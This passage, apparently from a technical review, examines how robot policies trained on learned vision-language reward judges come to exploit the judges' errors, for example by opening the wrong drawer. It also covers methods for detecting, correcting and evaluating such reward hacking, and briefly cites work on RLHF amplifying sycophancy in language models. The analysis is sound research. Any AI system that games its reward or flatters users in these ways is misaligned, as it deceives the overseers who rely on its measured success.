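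The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets as updating a prior belief on evidence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(\tau)$ to zero:

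$$r(\tau)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}+1\Big)+\mu=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(\tau)$ gives

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each rollout by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. With $\beta=0.5$, a rollout that scores 0.9 gains a factor of $e^{1.6}\approx5$ over one that scores 0.1.

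To see what happens to a whole category of rollouts, let $p_0(c)$ be the share of category $c$ before training, $\bar r_c$ its mean score and $\bar r$ the mean over all rollouts. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the new share is approximately

$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\Big(1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\Big).$$

A category grows if its mean score is above the overall mean. It does not have to outscore the successes. On the starting policy's drawer rollouts, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. With $\beta=1$, the approximation gives these shares:

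| Outcome | Mean score | Share before | Factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 1.32 | 22.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 1.29 | 18.2% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 0.86 | 59.1% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both grow at the expense of the other failures. Robometer's slight preference for successes only makes successes grow a little faster. This matches the individual test cases on the second layout, which the team ran from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five training runs, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

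Wrong-object failures would eventually start to decline, because the overall mean rises as the low-scoring failures disappear. If the mean scores of the three categories stayed the same, the decline would begin when only about one other failure remained for every 14 successes. The drawer policies had far more other failures per success than that.

Strong optimisation, with a small $\beta$, has a different effect because the exponential then favours the very highest scores. If most of those scores belong to wrong-object failures, these displace successes too, and the success rate falls as in the familiar overoptimisation curves. Luo and colleagues observed this in their restricted set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. The experimenter would have noticed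 that drop in success, but it does not occur under weaker optimisation.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had already proved the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. In their tests, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher mean score than correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. CriticHack adds a test with policy training, for which some of the predictions were made in advance.

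### How well the rule describes real training

The main drawer experiments limited the size of each update instead of using an explicit KL penalty towards the starting policy, so the rule need not hold exactly, but there is some reason to expect it to be roughly right. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends towards solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. Its most direct evidence comes from a small image-classification task and a proof for a simplified setting. For a robot policy, it showed only that reinforcement learning caused less loss of earlier skill than supervised training did.

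Luo and colleagues compared the rule with their own results. They reweighted the 512 rollouts of the starting policy, choosing $\beta$ so that the mean score rose by as much as it had in training.

| Starting policy and reward | Success, predicted | Success, measured | Wrong object, predicted | Wrong object, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layout, Robometer | +9.7 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
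| First layout, simulator | +14.3 | +14.5 | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| Second layout, Robometer | +4.1 | +8.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Second layout, trained verifier | +33.3 | +15.9 | −5.8 | −1.1 |

The verifier in the last row is a small classifier that the team trained on simulator labels. The rule gets the direction of the change right wherever the measured change is clearly different from zero, but its estimate of the size can be off by a factor of two. One reason is that reweighting can only redistribute what the starting policy already did, whereas training also creates new behaviour.

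Another reason is that the rule treats every rollout separately, while a real policy uses the same network in every situation. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this in a small language model trained on 64 multiplication questions. For each question, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. Both earned the same reward, so the rule predicts that their proportions will not change. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because training on every other question penalised that answer. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, not clearly different from the start. With a larger learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points.

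If robot policies behave similarly, an error the judge makes in every scene will grow more than the rule predicts and an error confined to one scene will grow less, but the mean scores alone don't show either effect.

The rule was more accurate in the restricted set-up. Across 26 combinations of task, judge and algorithm, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. These predictions were not forecasts, because they used the reward gain measured after training. A simpler quantity that doesn't require the reward gain also worked. On the drawer task with Robometer, the gap between a failure's mean score and the overall mean had a correlation of 0.80 with the change in wrong-object failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10. Splitting AUROC by failure type therefore helps to find weaknesses but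 is a poor guide to whether training will amplify them.

### Predictions made before training

The second task was to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. Stacking the decoy counted as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy was trained on equal numbers of demonstrations of stacking the target and stacking the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked.

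Once the robot learns to stack reliably, its choice of position decides whether it stacks the target or the decoy. The relevant comparison is then between the scores of decoy stacks and target stacks, rather than between decoy stacks and the average rollout.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the lower of two positions in the camera image. With a decoy that was nearly the same red as the target, this preference outweighed the difference between the cubes. The team fixed its predictions for three placements before training in each of them:

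- With the target in the upper position and the near-red decoy in the lower one, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the rule predicted more wrong-object failures. They rose from 20% to 69% over three training runs.
- With the two cubes swapped, target stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52, so the rule predicted no increase. Wrong-object failures fell from 18% to zero.
- With the target back in the upper position and a decoy that was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue, the rule again predicted no increase. Robometer gave blue stacks very low scores, and the policy used the same preference for position with both decoys. Wrong-object failures again fell from 18% to zero.

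Policies trained on the simulator's success signal stopped stacking the decoy in all three placements. In the two placements without a predicted increase, the Robometer policies also reached success rates above 80%. With the same judge, policy and task, the result was either good or very bad depending on where the cubes lay. A developer who tested only one of the safe placements would have had no reason to distrust Robometer.

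### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the judge.
4. Flag the judge if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the rollouts they compete with.

The check takes 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The labels can come from a simulator or from a person watching the videos. The team also applied the check to the 120 real trials of the starting drawer policy. Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all rollouts, so the check would have flagged Robometer on real video as well. Successes averaged only 0.34, but this comparison is based on just 13 successes and 10 wrong-object failures.

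The table shows the seven studies of ordinary judges. Two of the stacking means are missing from the paper's summary, so the values here come from its scores for each position and decoy.

| Study | Wrong-object mean | Mean of competing rollouts | Prediction | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
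| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, target upper, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target lower, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target upper, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All seven predictions were right, as were two more for the repaired reward described below. The team made seven of the nine before training, all except those for the two drawer studies that used Robometer's plain success probability. The nine studies cover only two tasks and three starting policies, so they are not nine independent tests. The size of the gap also poorly predicts the size of the effect. The first three drawer studies have gaps of 0.29, 0.16 and 0.07, but their wrong-object failures rose by almost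 the same amount.

The check depends on knowing which rollouts compete. In the last two stacking studies, wrong-object failures scored above the mean of all rollouts (0.34 and 0.30). Had the team used that mean, as it did for the drawer, the check would have wrongly predicted an increase in these failures in both studies. To choose the right comparison, the team had to know that the policy picked cubes by position, which the team learned by swapping the cubes. Someone with a new task would need a similar experiment or a good guess.

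A judge that passes the check may still be unsafe under strong optimisation, because the check uses only means. Shapira and colleagues show that a few responses with extremely high scores can reverse the direction of change as optimisation gets stronger. The check also covers only the failures that someone thought to label. It would have missed this problem if all failures had been in a single category, and it cannot give a useful estimate for a failure that the starting policy almost never produces.

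### Removing the credit for moving the wrong object

When the check flags a judge, training more gently does not solve the problem. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures were already rising a quarter of the way through training and kept rising at each later test. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the problem worse, because Robometer ranked the two instructions in the wrong order.

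Luo and colleagues instead changed the images given to Robometer. After each simulated rollout, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight video frames, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the edited video. If the robot had pulled out the upper drawer, the edited video showed that drawer in its original position, so the robot appeared to have achieved nothing.

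On the starting policy's drawer rollouts, the edited videos lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score of successes barely fell, to 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures, and training largely confirmed this. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points and success by 14.1, almost exactly as with the simulator's own reward. In the stacking placement where wrong-object failures had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the originals.

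Two controls show why the repair worked. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back left the problem in place on both tasks, so the second rendering did not explain the improvement. Giving no reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm was far too strict for the drawers. The starting policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule cut the number of successes to 25 of 512.

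The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs the simulator's full state and a list of the objects named in the instruction. That list is harder to write for "clear the table" than for "open the middle drawer". Putting the other objects back also hides any damage to them, so a robot that knocks over a glass while opening the correct drawer would lose no reward. The repair can be used when a policy trains in simulation before moving to hardware, as in these experiments, but a robot that learns from real attempts has no stored state to restore. The repair also doesn't help with failures that involve the named object itself, such as an arm that hides the middle drawer from the camera.

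## Using one judge both to train and to evaluate a policy

In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues could see wrong-object failures spreading because the simulator recorded which drawer had moved. Without such a record, the judge that supplied the reward can't reliably measure how often the trained policy succeeds, because training has made the policy do whatever that judge rewards. A judge that accepted the wrong drawer during training will accept it again during evaluation and count the failures the policy learned as successes. Running more test rollouts doesn't help, because the judge repeats the same mistake.

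### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge that makes mistakes can still measure a policy accurately if the evaluator knows its error rates. For a policy with true success rate $s$, the judge accepts a share

$$p=\text{TPR}\cdot s+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-s)$$

of the rollouts, where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. Solving for $s$ gives the standard correction:

$$s=\frac{p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

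Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10% on the starting policy's rollouts. Training on its scores then doubles the policy's true success rate, but the judge now scores half of the remaining failures as successes. The last column shows the result of applying the correction with the original error rates.

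| | True success | False-positive rate | Judged success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 27% | 20% |
| After training | 40% | 50% | 68% | 68% |

The correction works perfectly before training and does nothing afterwards. With the original rates, false successes and missed successes would cancel at a judged rate of $0.10/0.15\approx67\%$, so the formula barely changes a result of 68%. The reported improvement is 48 percentage points, while the real one is 20. If only the false-positive rate has changed, from $f$ to $f'$, the corrected rate is too high by

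$$\frac{(f'-f)(1-s)}{\text{TPR}-f},$$

which here is $0.40\times0.60/0.85$, or 28 points.

This cannot be detected from the judge's output alone. The judged success rate would be 68% for the policy in the table, but also for a policy that succeeds 68% of the time if the judge's error rates had not changed. With the new false-positive rate of 50%, the formula again gives the correct success rate, $(0.68-0.50)/(0.95-0.50)=40\%$. But to measure the false-positive rate, someone has to label the trained policy's failures without relying on the judge.

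The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. Over 100 rollouts, a judged rate of 68% has a standard error of about 4.7 points. Dividing by 0.45 raises this to about 10 points, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly. A person labelling the same 100 rollouts would get a standard error of about 5 points, so here the judge would save labour only if it scored many more rollouts than a person could.

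### The same judge, a related judge and an independent measurement

Evaluating with a different judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the reward model. Suppose that each accepts 10% of the starting policy's failures. If their errors are independent, the evaluation judge accepts 10% of the failures that the reward model accepts. If instead 6% of all failures get past both judges, that share is 60%. The overlap hardly matters before training, but training makes the failures that the reward model accepts common.

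The choice of judge would change the reported success rate of the trained policy in the table as follows. The calculation assumes that the second judge also recognises 95% of successes, and that training changes only how many failures the first judge mistakes for successes.

| Who evaluates the trained policy | Reported success |
|---|---|
| Same judge | 68% |
| Second judge, errors partly shared | 57% |
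| Second judge, independent errors | 44% |
| Ground truth | 40% |

A second judge with the same error rate on a benchmark can be almost as misleading as the first if it accepts many of the same failures. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the second judge accepts the failures that the first one accepts.

An independent measurement uses evidence that the reward model did not receive, such as the simulator's record of drawer positions or a tape measurement of a real cabinet. Having people watch the same video as the judge is not enough, because the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled people too. Some outcomes need a separate test. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a robot has to wash a cup, and completing the washing motions does not show that the cup is clean.

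### Shared errors among judges built on Qwen3-VL

RoboReward, Robometer and SOLE-R1 are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL. So is the evaluator in *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which scores generated robot videos and matched the human score on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. A developer who trains a policy with one of these judges and tests it with another is therefore using two models derived from Qwen3-VL.

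The clearest evidence that two judges can share errors comes from the drawer task of Luo and colleagues. Robometer and RoboReward 8B confused the same drawers, and training with either one made wrong-object failures more common, by about the same amount. RoboReward would have been a poor check on the policies trained with Robometer, because it gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures nearly the maximum score on average.

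On the dish-rack task, however, RoboReward 4B often mistook failures for successes and Robometer never did, although the two judges scored attempts by different policies. SOLE-R1 made this mistake much less often than GPT-5 and the Gemini models did, so additional training can change the kind of error a judge makes.

Judges with different base models can also share errors. Lee and colleagues saw Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 give full marks while the toy monkey was apparently still in the gripper, and RoboReward 4B gave full marks for corn dropped near a pot. In both cases the robot had done most of the task but had not put the object in the right place. Some errors come from the cameras rather than the model, so any judge that sees the same images can make them. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no access to contact forces or the stability of a grasp, so it may miss a failure until it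 becomes visible.

All this evidence is indirect. A direct test would run the judges on the same labelled failures, preferably from policies trained with one of the judges, and count how often two judges accept the same failure. Until someone runs this test, a different base model gives some reason to hope that the judges will make different errors, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Imagined rollouts in WorldGym

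Evaluation inside a world model adds another source of error, because the model predicts the robot's movements and their effects. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced a system of this kind, later named WorldGym. Starting from a single image, the policy chooses actions, the video model generates the next frames, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next actions. GPT-4o then judges from the generated video whether the robot completed the task.

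The team first tested GPT-4o alone, on videos with known outcomes. It correctly labelled 95% of successes in LIBERO's Object suite and 81% in videos of a real robot, and it labelled very few failures as successes. The team then ran policies in both the video model and the LIBERO simulator, which supplied the true success rates. The lower three rows show results for the policy OpenVLA with random noise added to its actions.

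| Policy and tasks | True success | Success in the video model, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 47% | 16% |
| Slight noise, all suites | 9% | 50% |
| Moderate noise, all suites | 6% | 28% |
| Strong noise, all suites | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues stress that the order is correct among the four suites and among the three noise levels. However, the order is wrong when the two groups are compared. Averaged over the suites, OpenVLA without noise has a true success rate of about 67% and a judged rate of 42%. The slightly noisy version has a higher judged rate, 50%, but a true rate of only about 9%. The standard error of that 50% is 15 points, so the reversal could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the 41-point gap between the noisy version's judged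 and true rates.

The video model's training data included OpenVLA's rollouts, so it covered the policy's normal actions but not the noisy ones. Reinforcement learning can also lead a policy to actions outside the training data, and a video model that tends to show such actions succeeding would overrate the trained policy.

To find the source of such an error, let $J$ be the judged success rate, $V$ the share of generated videos that really show a success, and $T$ the true success rate when the policy runs outside the video model. Then

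$$J-T=(J-V)+(V-T).$$

The first difference is the judge's error, and the second is the video model's. People can measure $V$ by labelling the generated videos. If GPT-4o accepted as few failures in generated videos as in ordinary ones, a judged rate of 50% would mean that at least about half of the videos showed a success, and nearly all of the 41-point error would come from the video model. Some evidence supports this assumption. With an earlier prompt that showed only the first and last frames, GPT-4o's accuracy on the four suites was between 65% and 83% for generated videos and between 59% and 83% for simulator videos. Those figures do not cover the noisy policies separately.

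A policy can exploit the video model even when the judge is perfect. In one of the team's generated videos, a stove turns red before the gripper has turned it on. A policy trained in such a model might learn to reach towards the knob without turning it. GPT-4o would correctly report that the video shows a lit stove, as would a second judge or a person. Only running the policy in a simulator or on a real robot would reveal the error.

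Because the videos had a low resolution, the team told GPT-4o to disregard the identity of objects where necessary. If the task was to put a particular item in the basket, putting any object there counted as a success. This may be acceptable for a rough comparison of policies, but if GPT-4o's verdicts with the same prompt were used as a reward, a policy would get full credit for putting the wrong object in the basket.

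A later version of the work compares the video model with real robots. Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGym*, report that success rates in the video model correlate strongly with real ones. According to Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of that version, the correlation across tasks was 0.78, and three policies had these average success rates over 17 tasks with ten trials each:

| Policy | Real robot | Video model |
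|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

These averages are very close. The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because RT-1-X and Octo differ by only 1.5 points on the real robot, with a standard error of about 4 points at 170 trials each. OpenVLA is so far ahead that even a crude judge would rank it first. None of the three policies had trained on GPT-4o's verdicts.

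### Training and testing in World-Gymnast

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, used the same video model to train policies. They started from an improved version of OpenVLA and generated eight rollouts at a time from the same image and instruction. GPT-4o gave each rollout a 1 or a 0. Training then used the normalised reward

$$\hat A_k=\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_k$ is the verdict on rollout $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight verdicts. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero.)

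This normalisation gives rare successes more weight. If GPT-4o accepts four of the eight rollouts, each accepted one has a normalised reward of 0.94. If it accepts only one, that rollout's reward is 2.47. Training therefore reinforces a rollout especially strongly when GPT-4o wrongly accepts it and rejects the other seven. The training also had no KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point.

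The final test ran on real WidowX arms through AutoEval, with 50 trials for each policy on each task. Each comparison policy learned either from demonstrations alone or from demonstrations and training in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of the same robot.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
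| Eggplant into blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

These success rates come from AutoEval's learned classifiers rather than human graders, but they are still fairly independent of the reward. GPT-4o judged generated videos during training, whereas AutoEval's classifiers are based on a different model, PaliGemma, and classified a real image of the final scene. The gains with the eggplant are also too large for ordinary classifier errors to explain. If the policy still succeeded in only 4% of attempts at the blue sink, the classifier would have to mark about 70% of the failures as successes to produce the reported 72%. The drawer results are much less clear. The 18-point gain for opening has a standard error of about 11 points, and closing did not improve.

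Other results in the paper are circular. Sharma and colleagues also trained policies with distracting objects, new instructions or additional tasks, and compared them inside the video model, where a VLM decided which attempts succeeded. The success rate was 58% before reinforcement learning, 74% after the standard training and 78% to 81% for the variants. Part of the gain from 74% to 81% could come from policies exploiting errors in the video model or the judge more effectively. The real-robot tests covered different tasks, so they do not show how far these success rates differ from those on a real robot.

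The team asked the VLM for five verdicts on each rollout and took the majority, which reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the VLM has a 20% chance of accepting a given failure on each independent verdict, the majority accepts it 6% of the time, but if the chance is 90%, the majority accepts it 99% of the time. Failures that remain after training on a judge's verdicts are more likely to be ones the judge consistently accepts.

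Papers on training in world models differ in what they measure. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes World-Gymnast as evaluated mainly on policy success, while the evaluation of another system, DiWA, also includes the precision and recall of its reward classifier. Measuring both policy success and classifier accuracy makes it easier to tell why a policy performs poorly.

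Video-model errors can also mislead the judge directly. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o scores generated videos from several cameras, and the wrist camera's video contains the most visual errors. Letting GPT-4o use that view to judge success harmed the evaluation more than replacing the graded rubric with a plain success rate did. The system therefore uses the wrist view only to detect failures of the video model. *World-Gymnast* instead stated in GPT-4o's prompt that the video might contain artefacts, which could make GPT-4o more likely to accept a strange-looking success.

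### Classifiers and people on real robots

AutoEval runs every trial on a real arm instead of in a video model. Zhou and colleagues compared its results with human-run evaluations of six policies on five tasks, using 50 rollouts per policy and task. The average correlation was 0.942. They also measured ranking error. For each policy, they took the largest gap in success rate between it and any policy that the two evaluations ordered differently relative to it, then averaged these gaps over all policies. The average was 0.015, so the ranking mistakes involved policies with nearly equal success rates.

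The team examined 50 trials of the blue-sink task more closely and found three false successes, in which the reset policy had also failed to restore the scene. A classifier that sees only the final image cannot tell whether the eggplant was already in the sink at the start. This error depends little on the quality of the policy being evaluated, so it probably affects most policies to a similar degree.

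All six policies were publicly released models that had not trained on rewards from AutoEval's classifiers. The high correlation therefore supports using AutoEval to evaluate policies like these, and for *World-Gymnast*, where the reward came from a different source. It doesn't show what would happen if the classifier also supplied the reward. A policy could then learn to end each attempt with the arm in a position that makes a closed drawer look open.

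RoboArena relies on people. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, had evaluators at seven universities compare seven policies on the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranges a scene, chooses a task and runs two policies from closely matched starting positions without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores the progress of each, states a preference and explains it. The basic model for turning preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, in which policy $A$ beats policy $B$ with probability

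$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}},$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the policies' abilities. The team extended it to account for differences between tasks, since a comparison on a task that both policies find impossible says little about either.

The evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. RoboArena's ranking matched the average progress scores from all these rollouts better than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did. Part of this advantage came from the study design, because the reference scores used the same evaluators and tasks as RoboArena's preferences, while the conventional evaluation used different tasks.

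RoboArena's main strength for evaluating a policy trained on a learned judge is that the person running the robot can look at the drawer from another side. But human preferences reflect more than success. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score and still preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward on thousands of RoboArena's scored episodes, so the reward model could learn the evaluators' scoring habits, and the same habits could then affect the evaluation. Atreya and colleagues have not tested whether dishonest evaluators could distort the ranking. They also warn that any measure may become less reliable once people optimise for it, though they consider this less likely while robot policies remain weak.

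### Choosing the best checkpoint

Using the judge's score to choose the best checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training) is a milder form of the same problem, and it occurs even if the policy learned only from demonstrations. Developers have a strong incentive to do this because real-world evaluation is slow. In *1X World Model*, a report from the humanoid-robot company 1X, Ho, Monas and colleagues estimate that fully evaluating one policy in varied homes takes days to weeks. One round of training can produce dozens of checkpoints, so the company has to select which ones to test in the real world.

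Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score exaggerates its success rate, even with a perfect judge. Suppose ten checkpoints all succeed 50% of the time, and the judge scores 50 rollouts of each. The standard error is 7 points, and the highest of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint will appear to succeed about 61% of the time. Scoring fresh rollouts of that checkpoint removes the exaggeration.

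Evaluating on fresh rollouts does not remove the judge's bias toward accepting certain failures. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of true successes. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 50% gets a judged rate of 52.5% if the judge accepts 10% of its failures. A checkpoint with a true rate of 40% gets 54.8% if its failures look more convincing and the judge accepts 28% of them. The worse checkpoint ranks higher, and will tend to do so each time the evaluation is repeated.

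Using a judge to select a policy is less dangerous than using it for training, because selection can only pick from a few existing policies, whereas training can make a rare exploit more common at every update. When the checkpoints were trained on the same judge that selects among them, the two effects combine. In the following example, the judge recognises 95% of successes throughout.

| Checkpoint | True success | False-positive rate | Judged success |
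|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 10% | 27.0% |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 56.0% |
| Late | 30% | 60% | 70.5% |

The judge gives the late checkpoint the highest score, although the middle one is better. If the developer tests only that checkpoint on a real robot, the test will correctly show 30%, but nobody will learn that an earlier version would have reached 40%. A shortlist for human testing should therefore include some earlier checkpoints, even if the judge scored them lower.

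### The case for one judge

A single automatic judge saves a lot of human work. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 24 hours of AutoEval takes about three minutes of human work, compared with about 16 hours for the same trials run by hand. The judge is also consistent. When they evaluated one policy nine times in a row, the first seven results stayed within about 10 percentage points, and they attributed the later decline to overheating motors rather than the classifier.

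A judge can also rank many policies correctly. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* introduces WorldArena, a pipeline in which a VLM scores generated rollouts against a rubric. Its results for eight general-purpose policies correlated at 0.989 with RoboArena's real-world leaderboard. Running the pipeline's 4,188 rollouts on real robots would have taken a great deal of work.

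A judge that makes errors can still rank policies correctly if its error rates are the same for all of them, as the *OSCAR* check of GPT-5 illustrated. Training or selecting policies on the judge's scores undermines that assumption. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly argues that a world model tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a modelling error. A validation study would therefore have to include policies trained on the judge's scores and measure their success independently.

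The training judge is the right measure for comparing how well two learning algorithms maximise the fixed reward it provides. It can also show that training has stalled, since a flat score means that the policy has not learned to obtain more reward. But if the score rises, finding out whether the robot now opens the correct drawer more often requires a measurement that the policy did not train on.

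## Reducing false positives and rechecking the judge during training

An independent measurement can show that a policy has exploited its judge, but only after training has gone wrong. Developers can try to prevent this by adjusting the judge before training so that it accepts fewer failures, or by correcting it during training. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from agreement tests and the success of the trained policies. Few experiments measured whether these methods reduce reward hacking.

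### Stricter thresholds

Raising the threshold on a judge's predicted probability of success makes it accept fewer failures. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this to select training data generated by a video world model. They ran the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ on five real tasks, such as scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard, and tuned the world model on the recordings. In each of two rounds, the world model generated 500 further rollouts per task. A small VLM judged these rollouts, and the policy learned to imitate the accepted ones along with the real successes.

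The judge was too lenient when it gave a plain yes or no, so the team accepted a rollout only if the judge's probability for "yes" was above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 rollouts they had labelled by hand.

| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

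Raising the threshold cut the false-positive rate from 44% to 11% and the true-positive rate from 68% to 45%. A higher threshold always rejects more rollouts, so it is useful only if it removes a larger share of failures than of successes. This one removed six of the eight accepted failures and five of the 15 accepted successes. Rejecting 11 of those 23 rollouts at random would remove at least six failures about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the higher threshold does better than chance is suggestive.

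Rejecting real successes does little harm when a video model can generate more. If half of 500 generated rollouts succeed, the plain rule would pass about 170 successes and 111 failures, while the stricter rule would pass about 114 successes and 28 failures. The policy would then have fewer examples to imitate, but a larger share of them would be real successes.

Losing rewards for real successes matters more on a real robot with a weak policy. If the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts, the stricter rule would reward a real success about once in 44 attempts instead of once in 29. Even under the stricter rule, 82% of rewards would go to failures.

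After two rounds, the policy succeeded in 86.8% of attempts, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only real successes. Each figure covers 250 trials, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. However, Guo and colleagues did not report a policy trained with the plain rule, so the policy results support the procedure as a whole but not the threshold specifically. The agreement test does support the threshold, but neither result shows whether it would remain reliable if a policy were optimised for high scores.

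A test with 40 rollouts can easily miss a rare error. If a judge accepts none of $n$ randomly chosen failures, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a judge accepts none of 30 failed attempts as successes, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is still about 10%. The *VLAW* test had only 18 failures, and the judge accepted two of them, so the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from 3% to 33%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 failures with none accepted.

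Raising the threshold also does not help when the judge gives failures its highest scores. In Luo and colleagues' second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. A threshold that accepted only those 16 would have had a precision of at most 19%.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false positives harmed learning more than missed successes did. It proposes a reward that an agent can collect only once per instruction, when the judge's score passes a threshold calibrated on known successes. This limit prevents the agent from collecting the same false reward repeatedly. The calibration guarantees that the judge will accept a chosen share of successes, but because it uses no examples of failure, it does not limit how many failures will also be accepted.

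### Confidence gating

A judge can also withhold reward when it has little basis for a score. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small model that compares short video clips and gives a higher score to clips that show a similar stage of a similar motion. The model learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, without robot data or labelled failures. It needs one successful demonstration for each new task.

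The method cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips $r_1,\dots,r_M$ and gives each a progress value based on its position. During training, it compares the robot's latest clip with all of them and finds the best match, $r_j$. The match counts as confident only if its score reaches

$$\delta_j=\max_k g(r_j,r_k)-0.5,$$

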